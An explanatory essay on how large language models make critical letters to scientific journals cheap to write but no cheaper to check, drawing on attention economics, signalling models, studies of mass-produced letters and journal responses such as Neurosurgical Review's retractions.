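# Cheap persuasive criticism and the economics of attention in science

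## Scientific criticism and the attention it uses

Scientific criticism is the work of finding and reporting faults in research. In the summer of 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* received a polished letter two days after publishing a paper on controlling malaria with the drug ivermectin. The letter accused the paper of neglecting research that showed mosquitoes becoming resistant to the drug. According to *Artificial Intelligence Sneaks Into Scientific Publications*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, that research was by Carlos Chaccour, one of the paper's own authors, and had not shown resistance. The episode led to *Robot pen pals*, in which Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues examined two decades of letters to journals.

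Chaccour suspected that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, had written the letter. An LLM can write a plausible critique of a paper within minutes, but checking whether the critique is correct still takes time from someone who knows the field. A correct critique helps everyone who relies on the paper, however little effort it took to write, but editors and authors have to spend that time before they know whether it is correct.

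### The channels of criticism

A critic can raise a criticism in five main places. They differ in who screens it (looks at it first and decides whether it gets any further attention), who should answer it, and what the critic gains.

| Channel | Who screens it | Who should answer | What the writer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review report | The editor who invited the reviewer | The authors, if they want the paper accepted | Influence over the paper, little public credit |
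| Letter to the editor | The editor, sometimes with outside reviewers | The authors, when the editor asks | A short publication, usually indexed |
| Comment article | The editor, usually with outside reviewers | The authors, often in a published reply | A full citable article |
| Preprint comment | The site's moderators, usually lightly | The authors, if they choose | Visibility, but no publication to list |
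| PubPeer comment | Moderators, who check form and sourcing | The authors, who get an automatic alert | A public record, with no credit if anonymous |

Authors have the strongest reason to answer peer review reports, which come before publication, because an editor has yet to decide whether to accept their paper. The other four channels make up post-publication review, where the duty to answer is vaguer.

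*E. Correspondence*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), lets editors reject letters that are irrelevant, uninteresting or lacking cogency. It also asks them to allow a range of opinions and promote debate, which makes a borderline letter harder to reject. Under the guidance, authors have a responsibility to respond to substantial criticisms, and editors should ask them to. Science Editor, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors, adds that authors need to hear about critiques of their work and have a reasonable time to respond. The journal of the European Society of Gynecology prints a letter and the authors' reply together. If the authors explicitly decline to reply, its editorial office publishes a "Reply declined" statement.

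What the writer gains depends heavily on indexing. According to ICMJE guidance, MEDLINE, the main database of medical literature, does not index a comment on a journal's website unless the journal later publishes it on a numbered page, so the same text can count as a publication in one place but not in another. In *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, the surgical oncologist Pandey (2026) argues that serial letter writers are attracted mainly by the fact that each letter counts as a citable item in systems that feed into promotion, funding and moves abroad. Letters have also done a great deal of good. The first warning that thalidomide caused severe birth defects was a letter to *The Lancet* in 1961 from the obstetrician William McBride.

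Comment articles are longer than letters, and journals tend to treat them like research papers. But Pandey reports that the *World Journal of Surgical Oncology* also puts every letter through the same peer review as a primary article, which protects readers and requires more reviewers.

Preprints are papers that authors post online without waiting for a journal. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn (2026) objects to the preprint server arXiv rejecting a submission for lacking substantive scholarly research, because in Hahn's view open scrutiny by peers is supposed to determine whether a paper contains such research. Under this model, peers' comments replace an editor's assessment, and the model fails if nobody has time to write good comments or read them.

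PubPeer is a website where people can discuss any published paper, anonymously if they like. Its *Frequently asked questions* requires comments to rest on publicly verifiable information and forbids allegations of misconduct. Moderators do not review the science, partly because they lack the resources, so a comment can meet every rule and still be wrong. Authors have a permanent right of reply, but few seem to use it. In an analysis presented at the Peer Review Congress, authors had responded on the site to comments about only 4% of the articles, and the journals' editors did not know the comments existed. Many of the comments needed no answer. Of 177 comments on research articles, 29 raised methodological issues, 5 identified errors, and 59 contained little more than links.

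### Attention as the scarce resource

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and soon there were many rabbits. More rabbits leave less lettuce, and Simon reasoned that information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Thus "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to ration the attention that is left.

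Simon went on to argue that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. A critical letter to a journal also takes up its recipients' time. After the critic has written it, the editor spends time reading it and perhaps consulting a colleague, and the authors may have to go back to data they last opened two years ago. The hours that the editor and authors spend make up the response burden, and the critic bears none of it. Economists call a cost of this kind an externality, and since Simon's work they have built formal models of how people divide limited attention.

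An externality is not a reason to silence critics. A flawed paper also burdens readers, usually more than a letter does, and a correct letter is worth the time it takes. But someone who bears only the effort of writing will keep sending letters long after the next one is worth less than the time it takes from everyone else. When writing was slow, this hardly mattered, because few people wrote many letters.

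The amount of text has grown faster than the number of people available to read it. Journal editors in applied linguistics and writing studies report that submissions have doubled or even tripled within a year, according to *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), an essay in the Chronicle of Higher Education. These are conference reports from two fields rather than a survey. They concern submissions in general, but the people who screen those manuscripts often screen letters too.

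Simon argued that a new office or computer saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. An editorial office that forwards every letter to the authors therefore saves no attention. Simon was not very worried about overload in ordinary life, because people can listen to a fast talker, go home, and find the hole in the argument the next day. This defence works well against one salesman but less well against a queue of them, because waiting a day doesn't shorten the queue.

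### Brandolini's law and the case against it

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before watching a political talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi. The economist Frédéric Bastiat had made a similar complaint in 1845, when he wrote that opponents could announce a half-truth in a few words, while showing it to be incomplete took "long and dry dissertations".

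Nobody measured the factor of ten. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* treats it as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers the weaker claim that refuting bullshit *often* takes more energy than creating it. Individual cases vary widely. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a pandemic video that took fifteen minutes to make, a ratio of close to a hundred to one in working hours. Mathematicians, by contrast, can reject an obviously bad proof almost at once. The food researcher Brian Wansink spent decades producing work that sceptics discredited with far less effort, though getting institutions to act on the errors was harder.

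The cases people remember are also unrepresentative, because they are the ones that proved hard to dispel. Most nonsense convinces nobody, so nobody refutes it. Editors still have to look at every letter they receive, including those that would have convinced nobody.

Elliot Temple, who developed Critical Fallibilism from the work of Karl Popper, thinks that refuting a false claim takes less effort than making it. In *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, Temple calls an argument decisive if accepting it means giving up the idea it opposes. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", however many black ravens people have counted, and one mistake in the engine can bring down an aeroplane with a thousand good features. Criticism is therefore easier than proof. *Brandolini's Law*, a dictionary entry that summarises Temple's position, attributes the popular view that refutation is harder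 to a picture of argument as scorekeeping, in which a critic must match every point in a claim's favour and then add some. Temple rejects this picture and holds that asking "Source?" is enough to answer an unsupported assertion, and takes less effort than making up the lie.

One commenter on Temple's essay objected that criticisms can be wrong too. Astronomers once reported canals on Mars, and a theory's defenders can often patch it to survive an observation that seems to contradict it. Temple replied that a "decisive" criticism can still be mistaken, because the word describes what would follow if the criticism were true. That answer is logically fair, but someone still has to check whether the criticism is true.

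The attention needed to assess a criticism depends on what the critic has written. If a letter points out that the percentages in a paper's main table add up to 108, anyone can check this in a minute, however long the paper took to produce. A definite claim is also easy to reject when it is false, at least for someone who already knows the relevant work. Chaccour had written the paper in question and could dismiss the point about resistant mosquitoes immediately, whereas an editor would have had to look it up.

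By contrast, a critic can write a vague list of doubts about any paper, because "all papers are flawed", as Morley, Kost and colleagues (2025) remark in *An Emerging Issue in Journal Publishing*. They describe a letter to their journal of primary care education, PRiMER, that read like a critical appraisal exercise and raised limitations the original paper had already stated. Pandey gives typical entries: the confidence intervals are wide, the model fit is uncertain, the authors should have used propensity-score matching (a way of pairing similar patients across treatment groups). In a study of a rare tumour, the intervals will be wide because few patients exist, so the complaint is true, but the conclusion may still be sound.

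In Temple's terms such doubts are indecisive, and the proper reply is to ask which conclusion fails. But an editor has to understand the study to tell that a doubt is harmless, and has to make that judgment again for each doubt. Debaters use the term "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish, for making so many weak points so quickly that an opponent cannot answer them all in the time available. An author who answers three points out of nine may seem to have conceded the other six.

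So Brandolini's law describes the vague list reasonably well, and Temple's argument describes the checkable error. Temple advises critics to turn a vague list into checkable errors by saying what the work is for and showing how each flaw makes it fail. PubPeer similarly asks commenters to supply the calculation when they find a result numerically improbable, and to analyse how a limitation influences the results when they discuss one. Both rules shift some of the work back to the critic. They help less with the exceptions Temple admits, since sometimes no clear counterexample exists, and a liar who invents sources can force other people to do real research.

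### What the effort of writing used to show

Until recently, the effort of writing criticism filtered some of it out. Pandey recalls that a reader who took the time to analyse a study's data and write a formal commentary showed real engagement with the study. *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection* describes a letter about low birth weight in rural areas that took its author about 60 minutes, without a language check.

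Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, an action that conveys information because weak or insincere people find it harder to take. The expense alone is not enough. What matters is that the action costs some people more than others. Suppose a published letter is worth three hours of its writer's time. Someone who has read the paper closely and spotted a mistake needs one hour to write it up. Someone who merely wants another publication must first read the paper and find something to say, which takes five. The first person writes and the second does not bother, so the arrival of a letter tells the editor something. In general the filter works when

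cost to the sincere writer < value of a published letter < cost to the insincere writer.

If an LLM cuts the time each person needs to ten minutes, both write, and the editor learns very little from receiving a letter. A reader pointed out in a comment beneath the PRiMER editorial that some effort remains, because somebody still has to go through the submission process, unless a bot does that too.

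The effort of writing a letter to a journal was never a very good filter. Pandey cites an author who published more than 500 letters in one year before LLMs were in common use. The effort also kept out people with valid objections. Kusumegi (2025) observes that scientific writing is especially time-consuming for researchers working in a language other than their own. A statistician in Jakarta with a correct objection might have needed six hours to write a letter, where a fluent writer with nothing useful to say needed two, and the objection might never have reached the journal. An LLM removes that barrier, which had nothing to do with the quality of the criticism, and the journal gains a useful letter.

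### Machine-written, insincere and wrong

People who complain about "AI letters" often treat as one fault three things that frequently occur separately: text produced by AI, a bad motive, and incorrect criticism.

Text written with AI can be sincere. The birth-weight letter's author had a real point to make before asking ChatGPT to edit the draft, once lightly and once heavily, and the point remained the author's own. Using AI also doesn't determine whether a criticism is right. The pilot study *Can artificial intelligence create human touch in medical writing?* compared a human letter and a ChatGPT letter that made the same five points of disagreement with a paper. Five of the eight reviewers found the human letter more appealing, but whether a point was correct did not depend on which letter it appeared in.

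Criticism is insincere when the critic does not care whether it is true and wants something else, such as a line on a CV. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this indifference "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. An indifferent critic will sometimes be right by accident, and plenty of wrong criticism comes from honest people who made a mistake, such as misreading a table.

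Each of these properties needs its own evidence. Provenance, meaning reliable information about who wrote a text and with what tools, is evidence about the first. A writer's record of letters across unrelated fields is evidence about motive. Only verification shows whether a criticism is wrong, and it takes the most work of the three, so editors are tempted to rely on the other two instead.

PubPeer asks authors who suspect a campaign against them why a commenter's identity or motives should matter if the comment is right and helps readers. They surely should not matter once somebody has verified the comment, but before then the answer is less clear. A moderator with forty comments waiting has to decide which to read first, and a commenter's record is some guide to which will be worth the effort. PubPeer's moderators judge each comment on its content, but they can whitelist commenters they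 have come to trust, and comments from greylisted accounts wait for approval before they appear.

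## Estimating who pays for a criticism

The response burden of a stream of letters depends on how many arrive, how long an editor takes to screen one, what share the editor forwards to the authors, and how long the authors take to reply:

total burden = number of critiques × (screening time + share forwarded × reply time).

In this illustrative example, screening a letter takes 20 minutes, the editor forwards half the letters for a reply, and each reply takes 180 minutes. A letter then takes up 20 + 0.5 × 180 = 110 minutes of other people's time on average. Writing the letter by hand takes 60 minutes, the time that *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection* reports for the letter about birth weight. Other people therefore spend 1.8 minutes for each minute the writer spends. If an LLM cuts the writing time to 2 minutes, the ratio rises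 to 55. Brandolini's factor of ten corresponds to a writing time of 11 minutes.

The ratio rises from 1.8 to 55 because the writer spends 58 fewer minutes on each letter. The editor and authors still spend 110 minutes on each one, so their burden rises only if more letters arrive. Twenty letters a year take them about 37 hours and a hundred take about 183, regardless of who or what wrote them.

In this example authors spend 90 of the 110 minutes, so halving the share of letters forwarded saves 45 minutes per letter, while halving the screening time saves only 10. Yet the editor spends the same 20 minutes whether they forward a letter or reject it, so they have little reason of their own to be strict. Forwarding does add some work, since somebody has to track the letter and coordinate the rebuttal. Pandey points out that at journals with small editorial teams this work takes time away from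 the primary research that shapes clinical guidelines.

The formula counts all this time as a loss, although some of it produces corrections. If half of the letters are correct, the journal and its authors spend 3.7 hours for each correct one. If one in ten is correct, they spend 18 hours, which is little time for catching a wrong dose but a lot for catching a mislabelled axis. Suppose a journal used to get 20 letters a year, 10 of them correct, and now gets 100. If 50 of the 100 are correct, the journal gets five times as many corrections and spends the same time on each as before. If only the same 10 are correct, each correction takes five times as long.

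### What cheap writing does to a signal

The formula treats its four quantities as fixed, but they can change when writing takes less effort. Screening is probably the most affected, because it relied partly on that effort. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), authors and reviewers may be doing their jobs as well as ever while the filters of science lose their ability to separate good work from bad.

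Job applications offer a way to measure such a loss. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used internal data from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs and attach a short written proposal. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying. To measure the signal, they had an LLM score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job details. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and pasted-in old proposals scored zero on them.

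Before ChatGPT appeared, raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and the hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Tailoring no longer predicted that a job would be finished with a five-star rating, and the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

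So the signal lost about two-fifths of its value in this market. Other things also changed over those years, and Galdin and Silbert could not see which workers used AI tools outside the site. To isolate the effect of losing the signal completely, they estimated a model of the market before LLMs and then removed the proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The combined gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time on proposals.

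Employers relied more on reputation instead. Before ChatGPT, they valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a bid $27.96 lower, and by 2024 that figure had risen to $46.24. But reputation was a poor substitute. In the estimated model, the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability.

Before LLMs, the average worker spent only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, yet this effort was still an informative signal to employers. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) model applicants' access to AI and show that it can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. It seems plausible that mistakes decrease when the old signal mostly measured something irrelevant, such as fluent English.

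A journal editor judging a critical letter also has an advantage over an employer judging a freelancer's proposal. The letter contains the whole criticism, so the editor can check it directly if there is time, while the employer has to infer the quality of work that hasn't been done yet.

### Ignoring, verifying or trusting

In *AI-Augmented Research*, the economist Kuhle (2026) asks how readers spend their time when writing becomes easier but checking does not. In the model, authors differ in reputation, and readers can ignore a paper, verify it, or trust it without checking.

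| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | An author's reputation: the probability, from 0 to 1, that a paper by this author is correct |
| f(ρ) | How common each level of reputation is among authors |
| n | The number of papers an author writes |
| c_w | The cost of writing; n papers cost their author c_w × n²/2 |
| b0 | What an author gains from each paper even if nobody uses it, such as a line on a CV |
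| b | What an author gains in addition if readers use the paper |
| u | The probability that readers use the paper: 0 if they ignore it, ρ if they verify it, 1 if they trust it |
| V | The value to a reader of using a correct result |
| D | The damage to a reader from using an incorrect one |
| κ | The attention needed to verify one paper |
| A | The total attention readers have for verifying |
| λ | The value of one more unit of attention |
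| c_v | The cost of verifying a paper, λ × κ |

An author keeps writing until the cost of one more paper equals its benefit, which gives n = (b0 + b × u) / c_w. If writing costs half as much, every author writes twice as many papers, as long as readers treat them as before.

A reader who ignores a paper gets 0. Trusting it gives ρV − (1 − ρ)D, since the reader gains V when the paper is right and suffers D when it is wrong. Verifying it gives ρV − c_v, because the reader pays for the check and then uses the paper only if it is correct. Comparing these payoffs produces two cutoffs:

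- Verifying beats ignoring when ρV − c_v is at least 0, so when ρ is at least c_v / V. Below this lower cutoff, a correct result is too unlikely to repay the check.
- Verifying beats trusting when (1 − ρ)D is at least c_v, so when ρ is at most 1 − c_v / D. Above this upper cutoff, an error is too unlikely to be worth looking for.

Readers therefore verify a criticism when its author's reputation falls in a middle band. They ignore it if the reputation is below the band and trust it if the reputation is above. As c_v rises, the band narrows from both ends until it closes at c_v = VD / (V + D), where both cutoffs equal a reputation of D / (V + D).

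What makes c_v rise is competition for attention. Adding up the papers written by all the authors inside the band gives Φ(c_v) / c_w papers to verify, where

Φ(c_v) = ∫ (b0 + bρ) f(ρ) dρ, taken from ρ = c_v / V to ρ = 1 − c_v / D.

Each of these papers takes κ units of attention, and readers have A. If that is enough to check everything, attention is free and c_v is 0. Otherwise c_v settles where the attention needed equals the attention available:

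Φ(c_v) = A × c_w / κ.

In Kuhle's example, V = 1, D = 2, b0 = b = 1 and every level of reputation is equally common. The band then runs from c_v to 1 − c_v/2, and the integral is Φ = 1.5 − 2c_v − 0.375c_v². If A × c_w / κ starts at 0.75, solving the equation gives c_v of about 0.35, so readers verify authors with reputations between 0.35 and 0.82. If the writing cost c_w then falls to a tenth of its initial value, the right-hand side drops to 0.075 and c_v rises to about 0.64. The band narrows to between 0.64 and 0.68, and it would close at two-thirds if c_w fell to zero.

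Authors now write about nine times as many papers, but readers still verify the same number, so the share they verify falls from about half to under 6%. Readers used to check papers by an author with a reputation of 0.5, but now they don't read them. They also no longer check papers by an author with a reputation of 0.75, although one in four of those papers is wrong. Across the field, the share of ignored papers that are correct rises from about 18% to 32%, and the share of trusted papers that are wrong rises from about 9% to 16%.

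Kuhle suggests that the model can also describe a journal, where ignoring a paper means desk rejection, verifying it means refereeing, and trusting it means acceptance on the strength of an author's name. Names do seem to influence referees strongly. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, which Kuhle cites, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the name of its junior co-author.

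The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that verification always gives the right answer, but real referees often disagree with one another, so they cannot always be right. Kuhle shows that the band still shrinks from both ends if checking catches only some of the errors. The assumption about reputation is a more serious worry, because the model treats reputation as the probability of being right. A reader who goes by fame or affiliation will make more mistakes than the figures above suggest, and the freelance employers' experience with reputation is not encouraging.

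### The race between writing and checking

The cutoffs depend on c_w, κ and A only through the ratio A × c_w / κ. If writing and checking both become ten times easier, the ratio doesn't change and readers treat everyone as before. The band widens only if the attention needed for a check falls by a larger factor than the effort of writing, or if more people become willing to check.

Kuhle gives an example in which checking gets easier faster than writing does. Starting again from a ratio of 0.75, the cost of writing falls by half while the attention needed for a check falls to a quarter. The ratio doubles to 1.5, which in this example is just enough for readers to verify every paper. As the ratio rises, the lower cutoff falls, so unknown authors are read again, and the upper cutoff rises, so established authors are checked again. AI helps outsiders to be read under this condition, and writing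 doesn't have to stay expensive.

That condition is hard to meet for letters. In the illustrative example, the writing time fell from 60 minutes to 2, a factor of thirty. The 110 minutes that each letter takes from other people would have to fall by the same factor, to below 4. The editor would have 40 seconds to screen a letter, and the authors would have 6 minutes to answer it.

How much this matters depends on whether writers produce thirty times as much when writing costs a thirtieth as much. In Kuhle's model they roughly do, since the number of papers grows in inverse proportion to the cost of writing. The growth measured so far is much smaller. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites an estimate by Kusumegi and colleagues that researchers who adopt LLMs produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on field and researcher. Submissions to Elsevier rose about 20% in 2025, from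 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to arXiv rose 14%.

One explanation is that writing is only part of the cost of a paper. Somebody still has to run the trial or collect the samples, so cheaper writing reduces the total cost by a smaller proportion. A letter needs no trial, so writing is nearly its whole cost, and the number of letters could respond much more strongly than the number of papers has.

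### When overload feeds on itself

In Kuhle's model, the attention available for checking is fixed. But reviewers are volunteers and can quit, a possibility Achim explores.

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their own work is and the editor does not. The editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is, and decides from this how deeply to have it reviewed. Scope works as a signal because strong researchers gain more from it than weak ones do. A weak researcher will leave the ambitious format alone as long as

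value of the extra review the ambitious paper would get ≤ extra cost of producing it.

When production becomes easier, the right-hand side shrinks. The editor then has to waste some of reviewers' time to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones. The editor can demand still more scope, which gives reviewers longer papers to check, or make imitation less attractive by giving strong papers less review than they deserve and weak papers more. The second option makes reviewers spend time on the papers where they learn least. Once production is easy enough, reviewers establish less knowledge per hour than before, or at best the same amount, even if the editor chooses the best possible policy.

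Achim assumes that reviewers give time according to how much an hour of reviewing contributes to science, so they offer fewer hours when that contribution falls, which increases the initial loss. Under one simple assumption about what reviewers give up to spend time reviewing, an initial loss of 3% grows to about 4% if 10% more reviewing would yield 5% more verified knowledge.

The decline can level off once the editor stops trying to tell researchers apart and treats them all alike, and Achim needs further assumptions to show that it continues. The losses also arise because editors can't observe quality directly. If they could, cheaper production would not reduce verified knowledge or reviewers' time. And since cheaper production saves researchers money and effort, society might still benefit overall even if peer review establishes less.

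The evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is mixed. Achim cites Silverchair figures from a major submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years that the data cover. These figures suggest that reviewers accepted about as many invitations as before, and that editors had to send twice as many emails to get them. Editors have more work as a result, but the cause looks more like growing demand for a fixed supply of reviewing than like reviewers withdrawing.

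*Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) shows that even a fixed supply can lead to a vicious circle. It models a prestigious journal with a limited number of slots. Authors have a rough idea of how good their papers are. Submitting costs them c, which includes the delay if the paper is rejected, and acceptance is worth v. An author submits if the chance of acceptance times v is at least c, so the least hopeful author who submits has a chance of exactly c / v. If acceptance is worth five times the cost of submitting, every author with at least a 20% chance submits.

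When submissions rise, editors have to ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less suitable ones, and reviews become less accurate. Weak papers then have a better chance of being accepted, so more people submit them, and submissions rise again. *AI and Publication Commons*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes similar congestion beginning with AI-assisted submissions.

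Bergstrom and Gross call this a "peer-review meltdown", though in their single-journal model it is milder than a collapse. The feedback amplifies a lasting change, such as a rise in the career value of a prestigious paper. After a temporary surge, submissions and accuracy return to normal, but more slowly than they would without the feedback. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that this slow recovery might explain why the change in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic has lasted so long.

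The same rule for submitting also applies to letters. In the previous section's example, a published letter was worth three hours of its writer's time. A letter that takes an hour to write is therefore worth sending if the chance of publication is at least one in three, while one that takes two minutes is worth sending if the chance is at least one in ninety. At two minutes per letter, a writer can rationally keep sending letters even when expecting nearly all of them to be rejected. If a tired editor starts accepting one weak letter in fifty, that is enough to make sending them worthwhile.

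An editor can break the circle by rejecting more submissions at the desk. In the single-journal model, this benefits authors, readers and reviewers, provided the editor's initial judgment is reasonably accurate. But real journals share reviewers. A journal that asks for a review gets all the information, while every journal that relies on the same reviewers bears part of the burden, so each journal rejects too few submissions at the desk. An editor deciding whether to forward a letter is in a similar position, except that the burden falls on the authors.

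### From papers to critiques

These models describe papers, and a reader who ignores a paper loses only the chance of a good result. Most people can also ignore a critique, but researchers whose paper is criticised may not be able to, because under ICMJE guidance they are expected to answer substantial criticisms. Pandey adds that clinical readers and trainees often accept a polished commentary at face value, so one printed without a reply can cast doubt on solid research.

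Kuhle's rule can cover this with one more symbol. Let ρ now stand for the critic's reputation, and let h be the harm that authors suffer if they leave a critique unanswered. Ignoring the critique is then worth −h to them and 0 to a bystander. They will check it when ρV − c_v is at least −h, so the lower cutoff becomes (c_v − h) / V. Take V = 1 and c_v = 0.64, as in the example after critiques became easier to write. A bystander ignores every critic with a reputation below 0.64. Authors who would suffer a harm of 0.3 ignore only those below 0.34, and if the harm is 0.64 or more, they check every critique, even from someone who is almost never right.

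The upper cutoff also changes. For the authors, trusting a critique means conceding an error, and withdrawing a sound paper by mistake would badly damage them. If D is 10 instead of 2, they trust a critic without checking only above a cutoff of 0.94. A flood of text can therefore lead the authors to check almost every critic, even as bystanders check almost none.

The size of h depends on the channel. It is probably high when a journal prints a letter above a notice that the authors declined to reply. It seems to be low for most comments on PubPeer, where few authors respond.

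Attention is also harder to share out than in Kuhle's model, where A is the attention of a whole field and any competent reader can check any paper. Answering a critique of a particular study usually requires the few people who still have the data and remember why they dropped a site. If editors forward half of a hundred letters and each reply takes three hours, the replies take 150 hours in total. That averages 90 minutes per team if each letter concerns a different paper, but one team has to do all of it if every letter concerns the same controversial paper. An editor can reduce that team's work by combining letters that make the same point.

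Critics' incentives also differ from authors' incentives. A researcher whose paper nobody reads can still post it on a preprint server and list it on a CV. This benefit is b0 in Kuhle's model, and it is why ignored authors keep writing. A rejected letter gives its writer no benefit. When b0 is zero, ignored authors write nothing, so consistent rejection should discourage letter writers more than paper authors. But because a letter takes only two minutes to write, rejection would have to be very consistent to discourage them.

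The models also assume that every paper takes the same amount of attention to check, but a definite error takes far less time to check than a list of vague doubts. Suppose one critique takes a tenth of the usual attention to check. Its c_v is then 0.064, and a bystander will check it if the critic has at least a 6.4% chance of being right, compared with the usual cutoff of 64%. Readers who would otherwise ignore everyone without a reputation may therefore check an unknown critic's claim if it is definite, made on its own, and shown with its calculation. But they need to see at a glance that the claim is quick to check, which is easier when it isn't far down a long list.

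## Recognising mass-produced letters to journals

The malaria letter criticised a trial of ivermectin in coastal Kenya. The drug can kill mosquitoes that feed on treated people. According to *Letter Mills* (Maier, 2026), the trial covered 84 clusters with 28,932 eligible participants, and malaria infections were 26% less frequent in the ivermectin group than in the comparison group. A physician wrote to the journal "to raise robust objections", and the journal forwarded the letter to Chaccour for a response.

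Besides the paper on resistant mosquitoes, the physician cited another paper as evidence that ivermectin does not control malaria. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, Chaccour had written that paper too, and it contained no such result. The letter took some of the editors' and Chaccour's time, but it misled no readers because the journal did not publish it.

Chaccour then looked up the physician, who had published no letters in 2024 and 84 letters on 58 topics in 2025. Another writer had published 234 letters in 2024 after none the year before. One group had signed letters in journals of cardiology, emergency medicine, endocrinology, gastroenterology, hepatology and immunology. A group might include a specialist in each of these fields, which makes its range easier to explain than a single physician's letters on 58 topics.

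### Counting 730,000 letters

To find out how common such records were, Chaccour and colleagues downloaded the details of every letter to the editor from 2005 to September 2025 in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical literature, more than 730,000 in total. Their preprint, posted in November 2025, describes three jumps in the number of letters published each year. They attribute the first, in 2013, to changes in how MEDLINE indexed letters, and the second, in 2020, to the pandemic. The third came in 2023, as generative AI became popular.

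The researchers then looked for authors who had moved from the bottom 5% of letter writers by output in 2005 to 2022 to the top 5% in 2023 to 2025, and called them "prolific debutantes". This group made up 3% of active letter authors in the later period and wrote 22% of the letters, or about nine times as many per head as everyone else. *Pandora's Box*, a journal column on the study, reports that their letters appeared in 1,930 journals, with 175 letters in *The Lancet* and 122 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. So the practice reached well beyond obscure journals with careless editors.

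A group selected for its growth will show growth, and some junior doctors take up letter writing in any three-year period. Comparing debuts over time is more informative. Pandey, citing a news report in *Science*, gives a 376% increase in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year after generative AI became popular, compared with before. At the old rate, only about one in five of the recent debuts would have happened.

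Chaccour and colleagues also borrowed two measures of concentration from economics. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone writes the same number of letters and approaches 1 when one person writes nearly all of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of the writers' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If ten people write ten letters each, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. If one of them writes 91 and the other nine write one each, it is about 0.83. By these measures, inequality rose sharply from 2023, and the prolific group gained mostly by displacing other writers. Journals have limited room for correspondence, so someone with eighty weak objections may now take the space that a reader with one good objection would have had.

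These figures cover only published letters. They exclude the malaria letter, which the journal rejected, and the other letters that editors spent time on before rejecting. The study therefore can't measure the response burden. It also did not assess whether the letters were correct, so the 22% includes an unknown amount of useful criticism.

The evidence for a link to AI is the timing and a test with an AI detector. The timing is suggestive, although the jumps in 2013 and 2020 show that letters can multiply for other reasons. The detector scored 81 letters by one prolific debutante as machine-generated, and the team used 74 older letters by another writer for comparison. This is reasonable evidence about the first writer but weak evidence about the rest of the group. The ideal comparison would be letters the same person published before ChatGPT, but a debutante has no earlier letters.

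Even if an editor knew for certain that an LLM had helped with a letter, that would no longer single out its writer. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, reports an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89% of open-access biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of LLM help. For all of 2025, the figure was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the others. The method cannot distinguish corrected grammar from a ghostwritten discussion section. An editor who treated AI style as a sign of mass production would therefore suspect many sincere people, most of them writing in a second language.

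### How three journals met the problem

*Neurosurgical Review*, a Springer Nature journal, stopped accepting letters and commentaries in the autumn of 2024, after submissions that looked machine-written overwhelmed it. It then began retracting items and had retracted 129 by February 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically*. Researchers at Saveetha University in Chennai had written 87 of the retracted commentaries, and two people at its dental college had written 35.

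The editor wrote in each retraction notice that the authors had submitted a number of comments within a short time and that the text showed strong indications of undisclosed LLM use. The standard notice does not address whether the criticism was right. One of the two dental researchers objected that retraction is meant for serious misconduct, such as fabricated data, and that undisclosed AI assistance does not affect the scientific record. The objection is partly fair, since a correct comment remains correct after its retraction. But the journal required authors to document any use of an LLM beyond copy editing, and it had no quick way to tell which of the 129 comments deserved to stay.

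Editors had accepted all of these commentaries one at a time. An editor can see the short interval and the shared affiliation only by looking at a batch of submissions together, which is difficult if different editors handle them.

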